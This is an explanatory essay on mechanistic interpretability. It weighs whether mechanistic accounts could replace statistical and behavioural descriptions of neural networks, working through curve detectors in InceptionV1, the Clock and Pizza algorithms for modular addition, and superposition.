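# Will mechanistic understanding of neural networks replace statistical and behavioural descriptions?

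## Three ways to describe a trained network, and what replacing one would take

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Engineers do not write the rules these programs follow. They set up a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers and let an automatic procedure tune those numbers against examples. The result often works well, but the engineers cannot explain why. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the tuned numbers to work out which steps lead from an input to an output. Much of what people know about networks so far has come from other work, chiefly testing them and measuring regularities in how they learn and where they go wrong. Researchers disagree about whether understanding the steps will ever make the tests and regularities unnecessary, partly because they disagree about facts and partly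 because "replace" can mean several things.

### What a trained network is

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

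The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the raw data, such as pixel brightnesses, and each later layer works on activations from earlier layers. The last layer produces the output, which in an image classifier is one score per category.

Most of the early work on mechanisms used convolutional networks, which are designed for images. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) explains that such a network slides a small grid of weights called a filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, with one neuron per position. For example, a three-by-three filter might have weights of −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch that is black (0) at the left and white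 (1) at the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore detects one kind of vertical edge, and a person can see this from its nine weights. Weights in later layers are much harder to read because they apply to the outputs of earlier filters.

The weights come from training. They start out random. The training program runs the network on a labelled example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, L, and computes for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

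w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and engineers repeat it over very large numbers of examples. The rule contains no term for whether a person could follow the intermediate results.

Anyone who has a trained network can read every weight, compute the output for any input, repeat the run exactly, and change any activation during a run to see the effect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this to the position of a physicist who could measure and move each atom at will. No natural science has this level of access to what it studies. Yet they can't tell from the weights alone which groups of neurons work together, what those groups do, or what the network will output for a new input without running it.

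The philosophers of science Kästner and Crook describe the gap as opacity. They define a system as opaque to a person who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for that person's purposes, so the same network may be clear enough for a company that only wants correct labels but opaque to someone who has to vouch for it at an airport.

### Behaviour, regularity and mechanism

A behavioural description records which outputs a network produces for which inputs. A statistical description gives a quantitative regularity in the data, the training or the outputs, without describing how the network computes. Scaling laws, for example, relate a model's error to its size and its training data. A mechanistic description gives the steps by which the weights turn inputs into outputs, and researchers check it by intervening on those steps.

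InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories, can be described in all three ways. The behavioural description is a table of the network's errors in each class, such as how many beagles it missed and how many wolves it labelled as huskies. A tester makes the table by running the network on labelled photographs that were not used in training. This takes little work, but the table doesn't show how the network would perform on photographs unlike the ones in the test.

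For a statistical description, the tester would look for a pattern in the errors that holds for more than one network. The blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* describes a good candidate. Images seem to have an inherent difficulty and classifiers a level of skill, and the chance of a correct label rises with skill and falls with difficulty. A related finding, called "accuracy on the line", is that across many classifiers, accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on another set gathered by different people. If InceptionV1 follows the pattern, the tester can forecast its score on new photographs from its score on old ones and the record of other networks, without examining its weights.

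The mechanistic description of how InceptionV1 detects a dog would go stage by stage, as in this hypothetical example. Early filters respond to edges and colour contrasts. The next layers combine edges into curves and fur-like textures, and later ones combine those into snouts, eyes and ears. A neuron further on responds when these appear in the right arrangement and raises the scores of the dog categories. Such an account needs experiments to count as mechanistic. A researcher can set the snout neurons to zero (ablation) and see whether the dog scores fall, or copy in their activations from a dog photograph (patching) and see whether the scores rise. Chris Olah and colleagues did work of this kind on the first five convolutional layers of InceptionV1, tracing how the network builds curves out of lines.

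Philosophers of science developed the notion of mechanistic explanation mostly by thinking about biology, well before anyone applied it to networks. Kästner and Crook take three activities from that literature. Decomposition splits what a system does into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part, and recomposition rebuilds the system from the parts to see whether it still works. For a heart, the sub-functions would include filling, contracting and preventing backflow, and the parts would be chambers, muscle and valves. Researchers usually repeat these activities many times, and may split a part further into smaller ones.

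Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a mechanistic explanation must give a causal chain from input to output with no unexplained gaps. They contrast this with three other ways of answering a "why" question. A statistical answer cites something that changes the probability of the outcome, as temperature does for ice cream sales. A law-based answer cites a general principle. An answer by purpose cites what something is for, such as the heart's role in pumping blood. They also require that a mechanistic explanation be about the network itself rather than the other software in a chatbot product, refer to things really present in the network rather than convenient fictions, and be falsifiable.

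Another scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr, suggests that the descriptions do not compete. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition. At the algorithmic level, it adds the lowest digits first and carries when a sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or silicon. The paper holds that each level contributes something the others lack, which would seem to rule out replacement.

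The cash register example can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who knows the carrying procedure can derive every sum and no longer needs a record of past receipts, though "it adds" is still worth saying as a statement of what the machine is for. Marr's scheme also has no obvious place for a regularity that holds across many networks, such as a shared ranking of images by difficulty. So the argument from levels does not settle whether mechanistic descriptions will replace statistical and behavioural ones, though it makes wholesale replacement look unlikely.

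### Breiman and Efron

Leo Breiman (2001) described a similar dispute between two cultures of statisticians in *Statistical Modeling*. He pictured nature as a black box that turns predictor variables x into responses y. An analyst may want to predict future responses or learn how nature links x to y. The data modelling culture assumes a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, estimates its parameters and draws conclusions from them. The algorithmic modelling culture, whose tools Breiman said included neural nets, treats the inside as complex and unknown. It searches for any function f(x) that predicts well, and judges it by its accuracy on cases not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2%, including himself, to the algorithmic one.

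Breiman complained that data modellers draw conclusions about their model's mechanism and present them as conclusions about nature's. Two analysts can fit different models to the same data, pass the usual checks of fit, and reach conflicting accounts of how the data arose. Breiman had seen algorithmic modelling succeed in his work as a consultant. He was asked to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine, so he built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and the tree reached 95% accuracy. He also argued that an accurate algorithmic model can give more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs than a data model does.

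Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, replied in a comment printed with Breiman's article. The article read to him as a case against parsimony and scientific insight, and for black boxes with "lots of knobs to twiddle". He wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes" and that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office is content with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but a doctor who studies hepatitis data also wants to understand the disease.

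Efron later conceded some ground to Breiman. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* quotes him as writing that "Breiman turned out to be more prescient than me", because pure prediction algorithms had taken the limelight. But Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, still says that such algorithms need substantial further development before they can be used routinely in science. He illustrates why with data on the activity levels of 6,033 genes in 102 men, about half of them with prostate cancer. A random forest, which takes a majority vote over many decision trees, learned from half the men and misclassified 1 of the other 51. The lasso, a method that keeps only a few strong predictors, made 13 errors on the same split. But when applied to all 102 men, the lasso gave useful indications of which genes matter. Mentch and Hooker (2021),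 in *Bridging Breiman’s Brook*, likewise find "Breiman won" too simple a verdict, because many data modellers have taken up algorithmic methods and the statistical study of those methods has exposed the limits of putting prediction first.

The parallel with neural networks is imperfect because Breiman's black box was nature, whose workings statisticians could only infer from data. Here the black box is the fitted function f itself, which anyone with the weights can inspect. Breiman's worry still applies, since a tidy account of a network may describe the researcher's simplification rather than the network, and two different accounts may both fit.

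### Three senses of "replace"

A mechanistic description could replace the others as the accepted explanation of why a network does what it does, even if it at first predicted the network's behaviour less well. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts a precedent from astronomy. Ptolemy's earth-centred model, with its many adjustable epicycles, predicted the planets' motions better than Copernicus's first sun-centred one. But Copernicus's model was the one that Kepler could refine and Newton could then explain.

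Mechanistic descriptions could also replace statistical and behavioural ones as the tool engineers use to forecast or change a network's outputs. For this purpose, the effort a description takes to produce matters as well as its truth. Kästner and Crook expect mechanistic research to bring better prediction and more precise control, but they admit that it may take far more time and labour than methods that explain one decision in one setting. An engineer on a deadline may reasonably keep using an error table if it is adequate.

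The remaining sense concerns trust, or what a regulator, a hospital or an airport accepts as evidence that a system is safe to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish belief based on a model's track record from belief based on the content of an explanation, and compare a model with only a track record to an oracle. A track record is always partial because nobody can test every possible input. Even a purely black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, roughly 10²³⁶. Kästner and Crook rest much of their case on this point. They also cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which whoever oversees a high-risk system should "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. Kästner and Crook think good test results could not amount to such understanding, though this is open to argument.

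### Five conditions

To replace the other descriptions in every one of these senses, a mechanistic description would have to meet five conditions.

1. The network has readable parts. Each part stands for something a person can grasp, and a mere correlation does not establish this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property Z. A simple classifier trained on the activations, called a probe, can read Z from them. Removing the information about Z makes the network worse at its task. And patching in that information from another input makes the network treat an input without Z as though it had Z.

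2. The parts combine into an algorithm. A list of detectors for snouts and ears is an inventory, and the steps are still missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an explanation detailed enough to be "runnable", like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program.

3. The explanation is faithful. Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different methods, so matching outputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, is too weak a requirement. Their stronger notion, explanatory faithfulness, compares the intermediate results: at each layer i, the values sᵢ that the explanation predicts should closely match the network's actual activations xᵢ, over a stated range of inputs.

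4. The description is shorter than the network. A pendulum's recorded positions can fill pages, while an equation and a starting position reproduce them all. A billion weights restated as a billion sentences would explain nothing. Shortness is not sufficient either, since a zip file is short and nobody understands data better for having compressed it. How short a description can get also depends on how exact it must be, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a guarantee of safety needs more precision than rough monitoring does.

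5. It predicts what outside testing cannot. Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no warning of this, and the failure made sense once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. As evidence for mechanism over testing the case is suggestive and no more, because a single photograph of a labelled apple exposes the fault. What the neurons add is a reason to expect the same failure with other objects and other labels.

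The different senses of "replace" depend on these conditions to different degrees. A correct explanation can still forecast no better than a benchmark. A forecasting tool doesn't need explanatory faithfulness as long as its outputs keep matching the network's. Trust in untested situations does require faithfulness, because an explanation that has only matched the network's outputs on tested inputs offers little assurance beyond those tests.

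### Two expectations

Some researchers expect the conditions to be met. They take the present lack of understanding as a sign that simpler, principled descriptions exist and nobody has found them yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the underlying conjecture Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for a network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

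Others expect the weights to stay opaque and statistical and behavioural descriptions to remain the useful ones. This would happen if networks relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which no explanation could make understandable to humans. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* expresses a milder doubt, a strong suspicion that no full theory of deep learning exists.

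## Two cases worked out in full: curve detectors and modular addition

The optimists' case rests heavily on a few early successes in which researchers worked from a network's weights to an algorithm they could write down. Between 2018 and 2021, a group at OpenAI worked out how an image classifier detects curves. In 2023, another group worked out how a small network does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Both networks are tiny by the standards of 2026, but these two cases are still the clearest examples of finished mechanistic descriptions.

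### Ten neurons that respond to curves

InceptionV1 developed curve detectors without being explicitly trained to detect curves. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported finding such neurons in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They focused on a family of ten in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation.

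It is easy to be wrong about what a neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the ten, neuron 3b:379, show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might take it for a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims: curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; the neurons respond to many sorts of curve, whatever the colour, brightness or texture; they have no second, unrelated function; and together they cover every orientation.

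The main evidence for the causal claim is feature visualisation. A program adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise one neuron's activation, using the same gradient method that training uses to adjust the weights. Everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more. The images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images.

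Studying only extreme images could still miss a second function that shows up when the neuron fires weakly. To look for one, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's orientation. His labels agreed well with the activations of 3b:379. But the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, and rarely strongly, so the researchers also measured how much each group added to its average activation. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of that average.

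Cammarata and colleagues attributed the large remainder to labelling mistakes and noisy images, and they had some evidence for this. When they visualised which earlier neurons had driven 3b:379 on the supposedly curveless photographs, they found that many of the photographs contained a faint curve Cammarata had missed. He had looked at so many curves that he had begun to see afterimages. Blaming the neuron's apparent errors on the person labelling the images needs independent support, though, and the researchers got some by drawing their own curves.

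Drawn curves have a known radius and orientation. Some of them raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. When the researchers drew angles instead, the neurons fired most for the angles that most resembled a curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. However, barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could change an activation by several standard deviations, so although "detects curves" summarises these neurons well, it doesn't guarantee how they will respond to any single image.

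To test the claim about orientations, the researchers rotated photographs and watched one neuron's activation fall as its neighbour's rose. The neurons' coverage of orientations had gaps, two of them large. *Curve Detectors* suggested that other neurons in the layer, each of which responds to curves at two different orientations, help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of candidate features. This revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the original family and that nobody could have found by examining neurons one at a time. The 2020 account was right about its ten neurons but incomplete as an account of how the layer represents curves.

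### How the weights build a curve

All of these experiments vary the input and record the response, much as a neuroscientist would. The description becomes mechanistic in the next step, when Olah and colleagues read the weights. The full curve detectors in 3b take their input mainly from line detectors and from smaller, cruder curve detectors in earlier layers.

The weights from one early curve detector to one full detector form a five-by-five grid, with one weight per relative position. When the two neurons share an orientation, the strong positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around them are slightly negative or zero. So the full detector adds up evidence for a short piece of curve running in the right direction at each point of the arc.

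A made-up example shows why the negative weights help. Suppose the weights are 1 at five positions along the arc and −0.25 at the other twenty. If the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five arc positions and 0 elsewhere, the weighted sum is 5. If a repeating texture gives it an activation of 1 at all 25 positions, the sum is 5 − 5 = 0, so the full detector does not activate even though every part of the arc is present.

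Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the activation. Full detectors for different orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. It makes the description much shorter than the weights, because someone who understands one of the ten detectors mostly understands the other nine.

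This reading simplifies the network somewhat. The two neurons are connected through two successive sets of weights, and the five-by-five grid comes from multiplying these together and ignoring a step between them that turns negative values into zero. Olah and colleagues also say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

If the account leaves out nothing important, a person who knows it should be able to write a working curve detector without copying the learned weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Curve Circuits*. They wrote a short program that set the weights of several hundred neurons over five layers, building up from simple edges to curves. On drawn curves, these neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, while the account fits into a few paragraphs. The hand-written version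 handled varied colours and textures less well than the original, which suggests that some of the weights left out of the account deal with those.

This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the network gets from lines to curves. But they compared only activations on drawn curves. It is harder to tell how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the artificial neurons in place of its own, because later layers may depend on small responses that those neurons lack.

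The account also stops partway through the network. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, notes that the curve circuit is not "end-to-end", because its output is a neuron's activation and not the network's answer. Olah and colleagues looked one step further and found that detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve neurons as one would expect, but this is still far from explaining why the network labels a photograph "beagle".

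The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues first estimated that the curve family would take a week, but it took months. They write that they understood the basics at first glance and spent the months on the details. A glance may be enough for a rough catalogue of neurons, but not to support a claim that a neuron has no hidden second function.

### A network that adds on a clock

The second case, modular addition, does run from input to output. If a meeting starts at ten o'clock and lasts three hours, it ends at one, because the count starts again after twelve. This is addition modulo 12, in which you add two numbers, divide the sum by 12 and keep the remainder. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, each with one right answer from 0 to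 112.

Their network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one layer. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: the number a, the number b and an equals sign. The network first replaces each symbol with its embedding, a list of 128 learned numbers. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, where 512 neurons process it. A matrix of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores (logits), one for each candidate answer c, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The numbers enter as arbitrary labels, so the input does not encode that 5 comes after 4.

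The researchers trained the network on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training question correctly but kept failing the test, so it had memorised the training answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported such delayed jumps, which researchers call grokking, in 2022. The accuracy curves show that something changed inside the network, but not what it was.

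### The algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. The embedding represents the number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number (the frequency). These values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Moving from a to a + 1 turns the point by the angle w, and p such moves bring it back to where it started, so the wrap-around of modular arithmetic needs no extra rule.

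The network now needs the point at angle w(a+b), but it has only the points for a and for b. Two identities from school trigonometry supply it:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The right-hand sides contain only products of values from the embedding, and the attention heads and neurons compute these products approximately. To score a candidate answer c, the network turns the point back by the angle wc:

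cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so they can sit in the output weights. This step is a plain weighted sum of the two values that the network has already computed. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is true of exactly one candidate, the right answer. The network repeats all this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

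score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. At frequency k = 1 each step is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62. This is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1 on the circle. Using the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the scores of all seven candidates are:

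| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b − c | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Score | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer gets exactly −0.5. For a wrong answer, the cosines for k = 0 to 6 are taken at seven evenly spaced points on the circle, so they add up to zero. The term for k = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. These six come in equal pairs (1 with 6, 2 with 5, 3 with 4), so one term from each pair gives a total of −0.5.

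The table also shows why one frequency isn't enough. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on either side score 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score about 0.998, and a little noise could push one of them above the right answer. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds the scores together, only the right answer gets a high score from every frequency.

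### Checking the algorithm against the network

A formula can give the right sums without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also had to find the formula's intermediate values in the network.

They started with the embedding and measured how much of it varies with *a* at each of the 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had a noticeable share, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies. When the researchers subtracted those, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the original size.

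The neurons' activations provided a stricter test. The output weights define ten directions in these activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each key frequency. If the account is right, the value along the cosine direction for frequency 14 should be a multiple of cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), so the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. Over all ten directions, the predicted expressions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. Such a close match seems unlikely to be chance, and nobody had programmed the network to use trigonometry.

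The researchers then approximated the network's scores with a sum of five cosine terms with fitted sizes. The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 questions, about 1.44 million in total, and the sum explained 95% of their variance. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When the researchers removed the key frequencies, performance fell to the level of guessing. Removing the other 95% of frequencies instead improved performance slightly.

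These results come close to explanatory faithfulness, though the agreement is not exact. The network performs better after ablation, which suggests that some of what the formula leaves out is noise that hurts performance. This is a favourable kind of error, but it means the explanation describes a slightly better adder than the network itself.

### Gradual change behind the sudden jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could use saved copies of the network to check how much of the algorithm it had learned at earlier points in training. They defined two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error after every frequency except the key ones is removed, so it shows how well the trigonometric algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the error after only the key frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network performs without the algorithm.

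Both measures changed smoothly well before the test accuracy jumped. The researchers used them to divide training into three phases. In the first, the network memorises the training answers. In the second, the trigonometric circuit forms while test accuracy stays low. In the third, called cleanup, the memorised answers fade and test accuracy jumps, after the network has already learned the general method.

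Weight decay removes the memorised answers once the trigonometric circuit can answer the training questions without them. It is a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With the settings used here, each step multiplied every weight by 0.999, so a weight that the training examples did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 steps. The network did not grok when the researchers trained it without such a penalty on weights. They also mention a rival proposal, from Thilak and colleagues, that an instability in the training procedure can cause grokking without an explicit penalty.

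Measures like these, which improve smoothly before a visible jump, are called progress measures. A measurement of behaviour can sometimes serve a similar purpose. The average prediction error of large language models falls smoothly as they grow, even where their scores on particular benchmarks jump. But as Nanda and colleagues point out, the smooth error does not explain why the jumps happen, whereas restricted and excluded loss each track a known part of the mechanism.

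Progress measures can explain a past jump in performance, but the usual way of deriving them prevents their use as a warning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier stages. Restricted loss, for example, requires the list of key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off a network that had already grokked.

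Later work did produce predictions. The same review describes a 2023 account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever gives the right answers with smaller weights. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of training examples grows, but a general rule does not. The researchers predicted that a network that had grokked would return to memorising if training continued on a much smaller set of examples, and that a network trained on a set of intermediate size would generalise only in part. They observed both effects. This supports looking inside networks, though the argument relies only on the two circuits existing and on the size of the weights each needs, so it doesn't depend on knowing the trigonometry.

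Liu and colleagues also found grokking in tasks other than arithmetic, and could induce or eliminate it by controlling the overall size of the starting weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that some researchers had suspected grokking was peculiar to transformers until others observed it in different kinds of deep network. These findings don't show that the three phases look the same everywhere, but the account has held up well for modular addition, where researchers know the full algorithm.

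### A different algorithm for the same sums

The algorithm is less general than it first appeared. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard. In the other, they fixed attention so that it always mixed the two inputs in the same way, which left the rest of the computation to the neurons. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with fixed attention used a method that nobody had described before, which they named the Pizza.

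The Clock has to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b, and attention that depends on the input makes this possible. With attention fixed, the network can easily add the two points but has no such convenient way to multiply them. The Pizza therefore starts from the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

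½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the line's angle, w(a+b)/2, depends only on the sum. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 both make 4, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 2. The sum 10 + 6 also makes 4, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three midpoints are on the line that joins 2 and 8, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that turn negative numbers into zero. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

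The method fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other. On the clock face 11 + 5 also makes 4, but the midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 1 and 7, whose sum is 8. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close have midpoints near the centre and are easy to confuse. This weakness shows in the formulas for the scores at one frequency:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

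Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The score of the right answer should depend on the difference between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network, and the two networks differed in this way. Zhong and colleagues also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two embeddings. The similarity should be higher in a Pizza network, which treats the embeddings symmetrically, than in a Clock network, which does not. It was 99.37% in the network with fixed attention and 33.36% in the standard one.

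The researchers then reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock could have fitted it to this network, found that it explained three quarters of the variance, seen the circles in the embedding, and reported the wrong algorithm. Breiman raised the same problem with data models, but here better checks did separate the two candidates once somebody had thought of the Pizza.

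The Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three. It makes up for the weak spots of one circle by running several in parallel. It also contained further circles, in which pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles lie close together. These extra circles reached only 16.7% accuracy alone and mattered little to the final answers, even though their arrangement seems suited to fixing the weakness. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they helped early in training and that weight decay later reduced their influence. If so, an inventory of the embedding would list readable circles that now do little alongside the ones the network relies on.

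Other networks in the study used neither algorithm, and some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. As the researchers varied the network's width and attention strength, the learned algorithm switched sharply between Clock and Pizza. The 2023 account of the Clock still holds for the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and they had checked it on other moduli, depths and amounts of training data, but it does not hold for every small transformer that adds. For now, the behavioural description "adds modulo 59" covers more networks than either mechanism does.

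### What made both cases tractable

Both circuits were small, which helped a great deal. The curve neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so Cammarata and colleagues could trace every path from them back to the image. The adding network has one layer, and researchers could run it on all 12,769 possible inputs at once.

The researchers also knew what the parts were supposed to achieve. They could draw a curve of any radius and state the correct sum for any pair of numbers, so they could check each guess about the mechanism against an independent standard. This helped less than knowing the algorithm in advance would have. Nobody had foreseen the Pizza algorithm, and Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they had not expected. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and a smooth surface on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects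 against a blurred background.

The mathematical structure of both tasks also made the networks much easier to understand. Rotating a curve gives another curve, so a description of one curve detector's circuit could serve for ten. Modular addition is periodic, and mathematicians have had tools for analysing periodic functions for two centuries. When Nanda and colleagues expressed the seemingly arbitrary weights in terms of sines and cosines, nearly all the coefficients were close to zero except at five frequencies. No comparable mathematics is available for recognising sarcasm or a beagle.

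The same features limit what these successes prove. Researchers can test every possible input to modular addition, which already gives them a complete behavioural description, so this case cannot show that a mechanism predicts what testing would miss. The curve neurons can receive unlimited new images, but a test separate from the mechanistic analysis, using drawn curves, revealed their fragility.

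InceptionV1 was also easier to study because its neurons mostly correspond to single features, so researchers could begin by asking what each one detects. Nanda thinks this correspondence is at best only slightly true of transformers. Even InceptionV1 has exceptions, such as a neuron in a later layer that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

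## Whether the parts of a network have readable meanings

In 2020, Olah and colleagues described neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. Such neurons make it harder to explain a network part by part. If 4e:55 is active, the network may have detected a cat or a car, and any explanation of the layers that use this neuron has to allow for both.

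For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong parts to read. Cammarata, who helped publish the example, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues misread both the neuron and the kind of network it came from.

### How two neurons can hold five features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts.

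The activations of two neurons, A and B, can serve as the coordinates of a point in a plane. Each feature has a direction in that plane. With five features, the directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. When a feature is present, the network moves the point a distance of 1 in that feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
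| apple | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| car | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| snow | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron A has a positive activation for dogs, apples and snow. Someone who studied it alone would find no common theme, because there isn't one. But the later layers can still tell the five features apart. To read feature i, which has direction θᵢ, they take a weighted sum of the two activations:

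reading(i) = A·cos θᵢ + B·sin θᵢ

If only a dog is present, the reading for "dog" is 1. The readings for its neighbours, "apple" and "snow", are cos 72° = 0.31, and those for "heart" and "car" are cos 144° = −0.81. The 0.31 is interference, a false signal for something absent. The next layer can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. That leaves 0.69 for "dog" and 0 for everything else.

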